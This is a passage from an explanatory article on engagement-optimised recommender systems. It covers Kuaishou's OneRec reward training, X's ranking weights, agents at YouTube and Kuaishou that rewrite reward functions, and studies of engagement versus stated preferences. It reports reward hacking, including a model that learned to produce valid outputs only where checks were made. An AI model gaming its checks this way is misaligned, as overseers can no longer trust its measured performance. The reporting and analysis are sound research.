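Most large feeds, like Facebook's, pick candidates and rank them in separate stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing these stages with one model that generates a video's identifier, much as a language model generates a sentence.

An identifier consists of three codes, ordered from broad to specific. Videos with similar content and similar audiences tend to share their first codes. The model predicts the three codes in order from a user's viewing history. If each code comes from a list of 8,192, there are about 550 billion possible identifiers. The catalogue has only a few billion videos, so nearly all possible identifiers match no video.

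In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict which videos users were shown in the past. The old recommender chose those videos, so the model mostly learns to imitate it. Kuaishou added reinforcement learning so that the model could do better than the old recommender.

### The P-Score

The reward model produces a number called the P-Score, for "preference score". It contains separate predictors for reactions such as clicking, watching for a long time, liking and commenting. A final network combines their internal signals with information about the user and the video. Engineers train this network with the loss

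$$L = -\sum_k w_k\big[\,y_k \log p + (1-y_k)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the P-Score, $y_k$ is 1 if the user reacted in way $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reaction.

Zhou and colleagues present the P-Score as an improvement on adding up predictions with hand-set weights, which are hard to tune and the same for everyone. The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best possible score for a particular user and video:

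$$p^{*} = \frac{\sum_k w_k q_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the true probability that this user reacts to this video in way $k$. A network that fitted its loss perfectly would therefore output a weighted average of the reaction probabilities, with the same weights for all users. A video's score would differ between users only because their reaction probabilities differ. Engineers still choose the weights, but now set them in the loss.

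Suppose viewing, liking and commenting each have a weight of one third. A video with an 80% chance of a view, a 4% chance of a like and no chance of a comment scores 0.28. One with chances of 70%, 10% and 7% scores 0.29 and ranks higher. As with Facebook's interaction score, a hostile comment counts as much as a friendly one.

To train the policy, Kuaishou samples 1% of users and has the model generate 512 candidate videos for each. The reward model scores all of them, and each candidate is then compared with the rest of its group:

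$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Each candidate video gets the value $(r_i - \bar r)/s$, where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 512 candidates' scores. If the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.05, a video scoring 0.40 gets +2 and one scoring 0.25 gets −1. Training makes videos with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Because the values are relative, the best of 512 poor candidates still gets a positive one. Kuaishou leaves out the usual divergence penalty and relies on continued training on logged viewing to keep the model stable.

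### When predicted viewing was the reward

To study reinforcement learning in a simpler setting, the team first rewarded only the view-through rate, the estimated chance that a user watches a recommended video. Two versions trained this way raised watch time by 5.35% and 6.19% over the old recommender, while the number of videos viewed fell by 13.5% and 13.9%, so the average view became more than a fifth longer. Zhou and colleagues caution that longer watch time does not necessarily mean better recommendations.

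Most of the fall in views was there before reinforcement learning began. The team tested OneRec with different numbers of candidates generated for each request, and these are the changes from the old recommender before and after training on the view-through reward:

| Candidates per request | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | +1.62% → +3.17% | −0.10% → +0.39% | −4.18% → −9.87% |
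| 128 | +4.61% → +5.22% | +1.11% → +1.49% | −12.75% → −15.06% |
| 512 | +6.32% → +5.88% | +1.66% → +1.75% | −15.54% → −13.88% |

Training made the biggest difference when the system generated few candidates. With 512 candidates, the number Kuaishou chose for deployment, training slightly reduced watch time and recovered some of the lost views.

The evidence of reward hacking comes from comparing the two versions that raised watch time by 5.35% and 6.19%. The first learned from candidates generated by the original model, and the second from candidates generated by the policy as it changed. The second version's predicted view-through rate was 5.6% higher, but it increased time in the app by only 1.56%, against 1.51% for the first. Kuaishou treats differences of 0.1% in this measure as significant, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points is negligible. The team blamed a poorly defined reward,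 "leading to slight reward hacking". The higher score did come with some improvement, since the gain in watch time was 0.8 percentage points larger.

Using the P-Score as the reward raised watch time by 0.21% on Kuaishou and 0.71% on Kuaishou Lite, time in the app by 0.26% and 0.22%, and videos viewed by 0.17% and 0.35%. The baseline for these gains is OneRec without the P-Score reward, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% or 6% gains over the old recommender. On a similar basis, training on view-through with 128 candidates raised watch time by about 0.6% and cut views by 2.6%. Unlike the P-Score, which raised both measures, the view-through reward raised one and lowered the other in all three rows of the table.

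The reward model contributed more after generation, when it picked the best of OneRec's candidates. Without this step, OneRec roughly matched the old recommender on time spent in Kuaishou's main app, with 2.0% fewer likes and 2.9% fewer follows. With it, time in the app was 0.54% higher than under the old recommender, likes were 2.4% higher and follows 3.2% higher. Some of this gain came from fresher recommendations, because OneRec was replacing stored results that Kuaishou had used at busy times. Compared with a group that always got fresh results from the old system, the gain in time was 0.20%.

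OneRec also showed users more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and re-cut existing material. The predicted reactions gave the policy no incentive to show fewer of these videos, so engineers added a rule that multiplied their P-Score by a factor below one whenever their share of recommendations exceeded a set level. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, and watch time held steady.

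### Identifiers that match no video

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at generating valid video identifiers. After this training, more than half of the identifiers it generated matched no video in the catalogue.

This happened because training makes low-scoring candidates less likely, and most of the probability they lose goes to whichever candidate the model already ranks highest. After many such updates, other valid identifiers become so unlikely that the model can hardly distinguish them from invalid ones. This was a side effect of the training method and earned the policy no reward.

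Kuaishou addressed this by adding a second reward, based on format. During training, it picked five candidates from each group of 128 and reinforced those that matched a real video. It ignored the invalid ones because penalising them would have caused more of the same squeezing.

When the team checked the model's five most likely candidates during training, validity among those five soon reached 100%, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. The model had learned to produce valid identifiers only where the team checked for them, which is a small case of reward hacking. Picking the five at random instead raised validity across all 128 to 95%. In live tests, the format reward increased watch time by 0.30% and time in the app by 0.13%.

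The same problem occurred at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. *GenRec* (2026) reports that a standard version of the same training method raised the rate of invalid outputs from 4.96% to 6.03%, even as reward scores improved. A modified version, which JD.com deployed, lowered the rate to 2.68%.

### Replacing the reward model with live reactions

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives two reasons for moving away from the P-Score. Generating and scoring hundreds of extra candidates takes so much compute that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users, and the team considered the reward model vulnerable to reward hacking. By then OneRec was handling a quarter of requests, so the team had plenty of real user reactions to its recommendations.

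The new reward depends mainly on how long the user watched. Raw watch time favours long videos, so Kuaishou compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length:

$$q_i = \frac{\text{past viewings of similar videos that lasted no longer than this one}}{\text{all past viewings of similar videos}}$$

If someone watches a one-minute clip for 50 seconds, and nine in ten of their earlier viewings of one-minute clips lasted 50 seconds or less, the clip scores 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1. Those the user marked as disliked get −1, and everything else gets zero.

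Kuaishou compared this reward with the reward model and with a combination of the two. The figures are percentage changes from the first version of OneRec.

| Measure | Kuaishou: reward model | Kuaishou: live feedback | Kuaishou: both | Lite: reward model | Lite: live feedback | Lite: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Watch time | +0.54 | +0.61 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.40 |
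| Videos viewed | +0.51 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.46 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Likes | +6.55 | +2.44 | +7.01 | +7.80 | +4.01 | +6.27 |
| Follows | +7.27 | +2.01 | +8.46 | +12.24 | +4.42 | +11.71 |
| Comments | +15.47 | +0.94 | +8.76 | +11.28 | +3.96 | +7.00 |
| Saves | +1.86 | +1.40 | +9.74 | +4.47 | +1.73 | +3.50 |
| Shares | +12.02 | +0.80 | +5.27 | +15.92 | +7.70 | +6.67 |

The version trained on live feedback beat the one trained on the reward model on time in the app, Kuaishou's most important measure, but only by 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points in the two apps. The reward-model version did better on likes, follows, comments, saves and shares in both apps, often by a wide margin, and on Kuaishou Lite it also led on watch time and videos viewed. Kuaishou attributes this to each version improving what its reward measured, since the P-Score blends many reactions and the live reward mostly measures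 viewing time.

These results are not evidence that the policy hacked the P-Score. To show that, the team would have needed to report the scores alongside the live outcomes and find that the two diverged. Part of every gain also came from a new, more efficient model design, which all three versions used.

The smaller differences between columns may be noise. Kuaishou tested live feedback twice with nominally the same set-up, and comments in the main app rose by 6.39% in one test and 0.94% in the other. With the reward model, comments rose by 15.47%, well above both. To keep the system simple, Kuaishou used live feedback alone in the full OneRec-V2, which raised time in the app by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite.

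### How direct is live feedback?

The OneRec-V2 team says live signals "directly reflect real user preferences". This is partly true, because the reward contains no forecast. The policy therefore cannot exploit a wrong one, and live feedback would soon correct an error like the one that put clip C at the top of the example feed. But viewing time is still a proxy for what users prefer. The team chose it because every viewing produces a figure and because it correlates closely with time in the app and with how much people use the app over seven days. The reward does not use likes, comments or survey answers. Clip B, which the user watched for twelve minutes and then rated −2, could still earn +1 unless the user pressed "dislike".

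In another experiment, the team kept the reward rule the same but changed which reactions the policy learned from. When it learned only from reactions to videos that the old recommender had chosen, time in the app rose by about 0.16%, but comments fell by almost 5% in both apps and people viewed fewer videos. Adding videos chosen by OneRec reversed both declines. The result fits the calculation by Gao and colleagues that fresh labels should reduce over-optimisation. It also shows that a reward based on viewing time can increase time in the app while people interact less.

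When OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group, likes, comments and other interactions rose by roughly 10% to 31% compared with the first OneRec, but views of creators' newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on Kuaishou and 37% on Kuaishou Lite. "Cluster density", apparently a measure of how alike the recommended videos are, rose by 12% and 8% respectively. The team called these trends concerning. It also acknowledged that its reward links short-term viewing to long-term value by a fixed rule and does not optimise long-term value directly.

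Asking users is a more direct method. The system in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player. The question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away immediately are never asked. Answers are sparse, as they are at YouTube and Meta, which makes viewing time a more attractive signal.

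Kuaishou's live-streaming team, which was still using a reward model in 2026, also preferred plentiful data. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that predicts clicks and steers recommendations as the system generates them. The team chose clicks because they are more common and more stable than follows or gifts. In a two-week test, the click rate rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. By contrast, *HGenPush* (2026), on push notifications for a video app, reports that training on clicks alone led to clickbait. Its system instead rewards what users do after they open the app.

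### Better scores, same engagement

A production test at JD.com gives clearer evidence that a reward score can rise without producing results. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a product recommender with a reward model that predicts clicks. The reward model ranks an item that a user clicked above one that they did not about 76% of the time.

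Training on the reward alone raised predicted clicks for the top ten suggestions by 9%, but those ten included the user's actual next item in only 10.4% of cases, down from 11.0%, and invalid outputs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Combining the reward with continued imitation of real user behaviour raised predicted clicks by 21% offline, and the top ten included the next item in 11.1% of cases. In the live test of this combined version, page views changed by +0.09%, the click-through rate by −0.09% and dwell time by +0.01%, none of them statistically significant. The only significant changes were small increases in the variety of products that users saw and clicked.

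To find out why, the team measured how far the reward model moved the user's actual next item up or down a list of candidates. On average, the item rose half a place in a list of 50 but fell a quarter of a place in a list of 128, probably because a longer list contains more unfamiliar products that the reward model scores inaccurately. When the recommender was uncertain, though, the reward model moved the item up 11 places in the shorter list and 31 in the longer one.

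Xu and colleagues therefore changed the training to use the reward only when the recommender ranks the right item outside its top third but the reward model places it near the top and irrelevant items near the bottom. Otherwise, the recommender learns only from what the user did. This version raised page views by 0.43%, click-through by 0.27% and dwell time by 0.23%, all significant. The two live tests ran in different weeks with different control groups, so they do not prove that the second method is better. The team also has not solved the problem at scale. Under the standard method, adding more training data led to reward hacking and a sharp drop in accuracy, so the team kept to one week of data.

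### AI agents that redesign the recommender

At YouTube and Kuaishou, AI agents now propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the live A/B tests. The test results serve as the agents' reward.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the YouTube version, which uses Google's Gemini models. One agent proposes changes and screens them on logged data. Another chooses which to test on live users and records the results for later rounds. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The system can run around a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for the manual process.

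The agents can also rewrite the recommender's reward function. They query user logs for promising signals, write a new formula and check how well a model trained on it predicts desirable behaviour, such as long watches. One formula that YouTube launched added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%). The agents also tuned four numbers in the reward using only live results, which raised the same metric by 0.05%. Engineers had spent several months on that task without finding settings that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the metric for the part of the site being tuned.

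Wang and colleagues rely on live "north star" metrics to catch badly defined rewards, but they do not name these metrics. They describe the goal sometimes as user satisfaction and sometimes as business performance, and the safeguard works only to the extent that the metrics measure user satisfaction.

Kuaishou's system, *AgentX* (2026), treats live test results as "the authoritative reward signal". Over three weeks its agents produced 374 ideas, of which 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for launch. Eight of those 10 were in the main feed, and together they added 0.56% to time in the app. Luck may have inflated that total, because the winners were picked from many tests. If none of the 100 changes had a real effect, two or three would still be expected to show a significant gain at the usual 5% threshold.

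One of the launched ideas shows how the agents respond to a flawed proxy. They had proposed boosting videos that people share, save or replay, on the theory that these actions indicate lasting value. The first test produced only a weak gain in watch time. The evaluation agent concluded that the score was too noisy and might be rewarding bait-like videos, which also attract shares. In the second version, the agents replaced the score $P$ with

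$$G(P) = \max(P - \tau,\, 0)$$

which ignores videos below a threshold $\tau$. They also varied the boost with how active the user was and tied the ranking more closely to viewing time. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and the change qualified for launch. The team calls $G$ a quality gate, but it removes only videos with few predicted shares, saves and replays. A bait-like video that scores highly on these passes straight through.

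Kuaishou has other safeguards, including human review and limits on harm to secondary metrics. Severe harm blocks a launch, but a change that does moderate harm can still go ahead through an exception process if its gain is large enough.

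## X: a feed that diverges from what its users say they value

Unlike Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) publishes the weights in its ranking formula, so anyone can see which reactions raise a post's ranking. Researchers have also studied X without the company's cooperation by asking users what they value and comparing their answers with the posts in their feeds.

### How X scores a post

X's default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts that the user follows with posts from the rest of the site. X describes the model that ranks them, Phoenix, as a transformer based on Grok, its chatbot. Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the feed adds up the predictions:

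$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that X gives it. On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
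| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers took this to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of a single viewer's reactions, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the predicted report subtracts 0.012. Without a large weight, such a rare reaction would barely affect the score.

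Replies count for much more than likes, and the formula gives an angry reply the same credit as a friendly one. Suppose a friend's post has a 10% chance of a like from this user, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". It scores 0.032. A post insulting the user's political party has a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested". It scores 0.124, almost four times as much, although the user is less likely to like it and more likely to dismiss it. The insult's chance of "not interested" would have to reach about 0.4% before the friend's post scored higher.

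X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, and separates similar posts.

Replies counted for more in 2023, when Twitter published part of its code. A file in that release weighted a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the weights multiply the predictions of different models, but it matters for research that relies on data from 2023.

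The published code has limits as evidence. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned whether the partial release in January 2026 would bring much clarity, partly because Grok's role was uncertain. The August release was far more complete and lets outsiders see what X rewards, but it came with synthetic data, so they can't reproduce a real user's feed.

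### Removing the reward for reply bait

X has kept changing its ranking. In July 2026, it moved up replies from people a user follows (Moon, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). In October its owner, Elon Musk, said new models would better predict how long users view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained how much these predictions would count.

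The latest release, from around the start of December, targets posts that fish for reactions. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the most detailed account. It is by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model. X now has labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and it looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. X says of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." In the example above, the label would cut the insult's score from 0.124 to −0.076. Mick thought the change was probably live but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

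The label seems designed for posts that ask for replies, so it may miss insults that anger people without asking them for anything. X has also written a rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they get more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity" in its code, but the rule was switched off.

The weights also changed between August and December. The weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72, but its penalty shrank relative to a like, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. One predicted "not interested" cancelled about 86 predicted likes in August and about 79 in December.

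### Whether users want the posts they get

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered analysis of data from 2023 that compares the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

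This is the engagement–preference gap on a live platform, and users judged posts from the feed rather than answering general questions about their habits. But the finding about preferences concerns political posts, so a user could dislike the feed's political posts and still like its jokes and sports.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feeds with users' own values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed 715 randomly selected X users on 19 basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which range from humility to hedonism. They then used the same values to score the posts in each user's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were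 more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them.

Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to engagement itself, since people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. X gives particular weight to replies, and replying is the natural way to object to a post, whereas someone who agrees can just like it. A model that predicts replies accurately will therefore pick out many posts that the user objects to, and a more accurate model will pick out more.

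The study does not rule out a more innocent explanation. Users may want to see some posts that express values they reject, for instance because a post reports what a political opponent is planning. Milli and colleagues, however, asked about the posts themselves. Together, the two studies make it hard to explain the gap entirely as healthy curiosity about the other side, at least for politics.

### What happens when the algorithm is switched on

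Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured how X's feed affects its users. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active X users in the United States through the survey company YouGov. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. They randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

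This design contains two experiments. Some people who had been reading a chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and some who had been using the algorithm switched it off. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
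| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Puts Republican issues first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Dislikes Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. For example, 19.6% of people who stayed on the chronological feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved them 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which was indistinguishable from zero.

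Three times as many people were in the part of the experiment that switched the algorithm off as in the part that switched it on, so a lack of data does not explain the second result. The reported figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the estimate would have been around −0.12, well outside that range.

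Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones. People who had switched the algorithm on then started following some of the conservative activists it showed them.

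A user who turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the activists it had led them to follow, because a chronological feed shows posts from all followed accounts. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had been assigned to switch the algorithm on with those of people who had never switched. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

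Most of the people who turned the algorithm off in the experiment had already been using it, so it had had time to influence whom they followed, and turning it off did not remove those accounts. This may also be why the chronological feeds tested on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 left political attitudes unchanged. That experiment only switched the ranking off, so it could not show that the ranking had no influence when people first encountered it.

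The result could also reflect differences between people who choose a chronological feed and those who accept the default. The chronological users were older, were more often college-educated, and used X more for serious news. Reweighting the data to balance these differences did not change the result, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make chronological users respond more strongly to an unfamiliar feed. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign new users to a first feed at random and later switch some of them to the other feed.

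The study also does not show that rewarding engagement necessarily pushes people to the right. Its effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, and neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed. The results apply to one platform in one summer. Musk's preferences could matter too, although earlier research found that the feed already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before he bought the company.

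Even so, the study provides field evidence of a kind of preference shift that researchers had mostly studied in simulations. The feed changed which accounts people chose to follow, and those choices kept shaping what they read. No single measure in the study shows whether the change was good for them. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on, but well-being did not detectably change.

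### Longer visits with less benefit

People can use a feed more without valuing what it adds. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating from a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves, one reflective and one impulsive, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform and wants to see a limited number of items. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can leave.

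Four quantities describe a visit. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average. Viewing an item costs $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability $q$ and otherwise gets nothing more from the visit. The impulsive self takes over after any given item with probability $p$. From these definitions, the expected length of a visit and the user's expected net benefit are

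$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term of each covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers items viewed after that self wanted to stop, which add to the length and subtract from the benefit.

Suppose viewing an item gives the user 1.5 units of value but takes away 1, and the user's reflective self wants to view five items on average ($q = 0.8$). The table shows what happens as the platform finds content that is harder to stop viewing but no more valuable.

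| Chance that the impulsive self takes over | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 8 | −0.5 |

Visits get longer with every row while the benefit to the user shrinks. In the last row, a visit would do more harm than good. The reflective self foresees this and stays away, so the eight items are what the user would view if they visited anyway. Engagement therefore climbs and then drops to zero, which is the model's explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

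Longer visits can also be good for users. If the platform instead finds content that keeps the reflective self interested for six items on average, and the impulsive self never takes over, the visit again lasts six items but the benefit is 3, compared with 1.5 in the second row of the table.

The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, but it harms them because it takes what they do as evidence of what they want. Changing its incentives would not help unless it also changed how it interprets behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend finding out which kinds of content people overconsume and relying less on engagement for those, rather than removing everything tempting.

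The model also bears on Facebook's argument that people will leave an app if it's bad for them. The reflective self does decide whether to visit, but in the table the user keeps coming back as the benefit falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and stops only when it turns negative. In practice, what a user gives up to visit varies from day to day, so visits would probably decline more gradually, but the decline would still be a late warning that users were benefiting less.

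### What it costs to steer the feed

A user who understands this could try to train the algorithm by refusing tempting content. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In this version, the reflective self decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm learns from what the user opens and recommends whatever it predicts will bring the most engagement.

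Suppose a tempting video keeps a user watching for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If the user opens both whenever they appear, the algorithm gets more engagement by recommending the tempting one. If the user still always opens the rewarding video, it brings more engagement on average only when they open the tempting one less than 40% of the time. Each time they skip the tempting video, they give up whatever enjoyment it would have provided, in exchange for better recommendations later.

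Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their interests. Those who don't plan that far ahead are better off following the recommendations, so the algorithm's objective prevails. Other users complicate matters, because some of them truly prefer the tempting video, and the algorithm must infer which kind of user it is serving.

The horizon can be long, but it shortens considerably if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. Even a button with no other use would work, because it lets users express disapproval without giving up the content. X's "not interested" option resembles such a button, and its large weight could make it effective. The effect of a single press depends on how much it changes Phoenix's predictions for that user, which cannot be determined from the published weights. The theorem also assumes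 that the algorithm correctly infers users' strategies, whereas real people have to guess how the feed will interpret their actions.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what users want on reflection is what they really want. There is a respectable case for the opposite assumption. People can say they want thoughtful reporting without spending any time on it, and saying so makes a good impression on the person asking. On this view, an evening spent on gossip is better evidence of what they want, because they gave up the time for it. Surveys record the people we would like to be, and a feed built from them would be worthy but dull, and users would soon abandon it.

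Some of the evidence from X fits this view. Gauthier and colleagues found that people given the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut down on X and reported no loss of well-being. Following an account is also fairly deliberate, so the new follows taken as evidence of a preference shift may equally be evidence that the feed introduced people to writers they were happy to find. People may also have good reasons for wanting to see disagreeable posts. Research on misinformation has found that some users prefer to avoid it, while others want to know what their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it.

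Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant also arranged a news feed for a fictional person, which was meant to reduce the temptation to give flattering answers about themselves. The participants judged these feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds also contained more reliable sources.

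Participants weighed accuracy and diversity against how entertaining and relevant a post would be to the fictional person, and did not fill these feeds with serious journalism alone. This suggests that considered preferences need not be as austere as the objection implies. But it is easier to be high-minded when choosing for someone else, and none of the participants had to use the feeds themselves. The sample was also small, and Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences. Only four of the 38 people who reached that stage fell into this category, so the gap was common in this group, but all the volunteers came from one recruiting website.

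General statements of values may describe ideals that people hope to live up to, but judgements of particular posts are less open to this objection. When Twitter users say that a post made them feel worse about their opponents, they are describing its effect on them. Behaviour also varies in how much it reveals about what users value. Returning to a site or following an account usually involves some thought, whereas pausing at an insult may involve none. X's formula gives a predicted reply a weight of 5 and a predicted follow a weight of 4, even though a furious reply is likely to involve less thought.

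### Feeds ranked by declared values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) reranked people's own X feeds according to the values those people said they held. A language model labelled each post with the Schwartz values it expressed, and each user's weights determined how much to promote or demote posts expressing each value. In an experiment with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In another with 250, participants set the weights with on-screen controls and saw the feed change as they did so. Both groups then saw the new ranking next to X's original, without labels, and had to say which was which.

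Participants could tell the feeds apart, so the system preserved something of what they had asked for. This became harder when they adjusted several values at once, because a post that suits one value may conflict with another. The difficulty then levelled off as they added more values.

To measure how far the new feeds departed from the old ones, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of every pair of posts in two rankings:

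$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation between X's ordering of posts and an ordering by the user's stated values is 1 if the two are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Across 188 feeds the average was 0.06, which means that the two orderings agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

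A low $\tau$ shows only that two rankings are unrelated, not that either is good, since shuffling the posts at random would also give a value of about zero. The recognition test rules out the possibility that the value ranking was noise. Neither result shows whether people would enjoy a value-ranked feed for a month or keep opening the app, which both defenders of engagement ranking and a company deciding whether to launch such a feed would want to know.

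Some evidence suggests that limited changes to the feed could have little commercial cost. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed had no measurable effect on engagement. But ranking the whole feed by declared values changes far more, and Facebook's stronger demotion of "bad for the world" posts did reduce visits.

Milli and colleagues examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. It reduced angry, partisan and hostile posts, as they had hoped, but its clearest side effect was that it may have reinforced content that agreed with what people already believed. Neither this ranking nor engagement ranking serves someone who wants to understand the other side well, because engagement ranking shows people their opponents at their most infuriating and a ranking by stated preference may hardly show them at all.

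Epstein similarly warns that the team's browser extension, which reranks feeds by users' values, could end up echoing their tastes. The researchers suggest alternatives, including algorithms that look for values shared across political divides and tools that give users more control. An algorithm that looks for shared values would serve a social goal that some users might not choose for themselves, so it would need a justification other than their stated preferences.

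The feed can also influence the preferences that users declare. If X changed people's opinions in seven weeks, a ranking based on those opinions would preserve the change as if users had chosen it themselves. Schwartz's values may be a safer basis for ranking, since psychologists regard them as more general than attitudes to current events, but they are a weaker guide to which posts a person wants to see. Ratings of individual posts are more specific, but the feed may have helped to shape the tastes behind a long-standing user's ratings.

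## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users' preferences

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithmic feed changed people's political opinions within seven weeks, but they did not establish whether training had favoured such changes because they increased engagement. Researchers have studied that possibility mostly in simulations, where they can read users' preferences directly and test policies that would be unethical to try on real people. However, they also have to write the rules for how simulated users change, and those rules partly determine each result.

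### Why changing the user can pay

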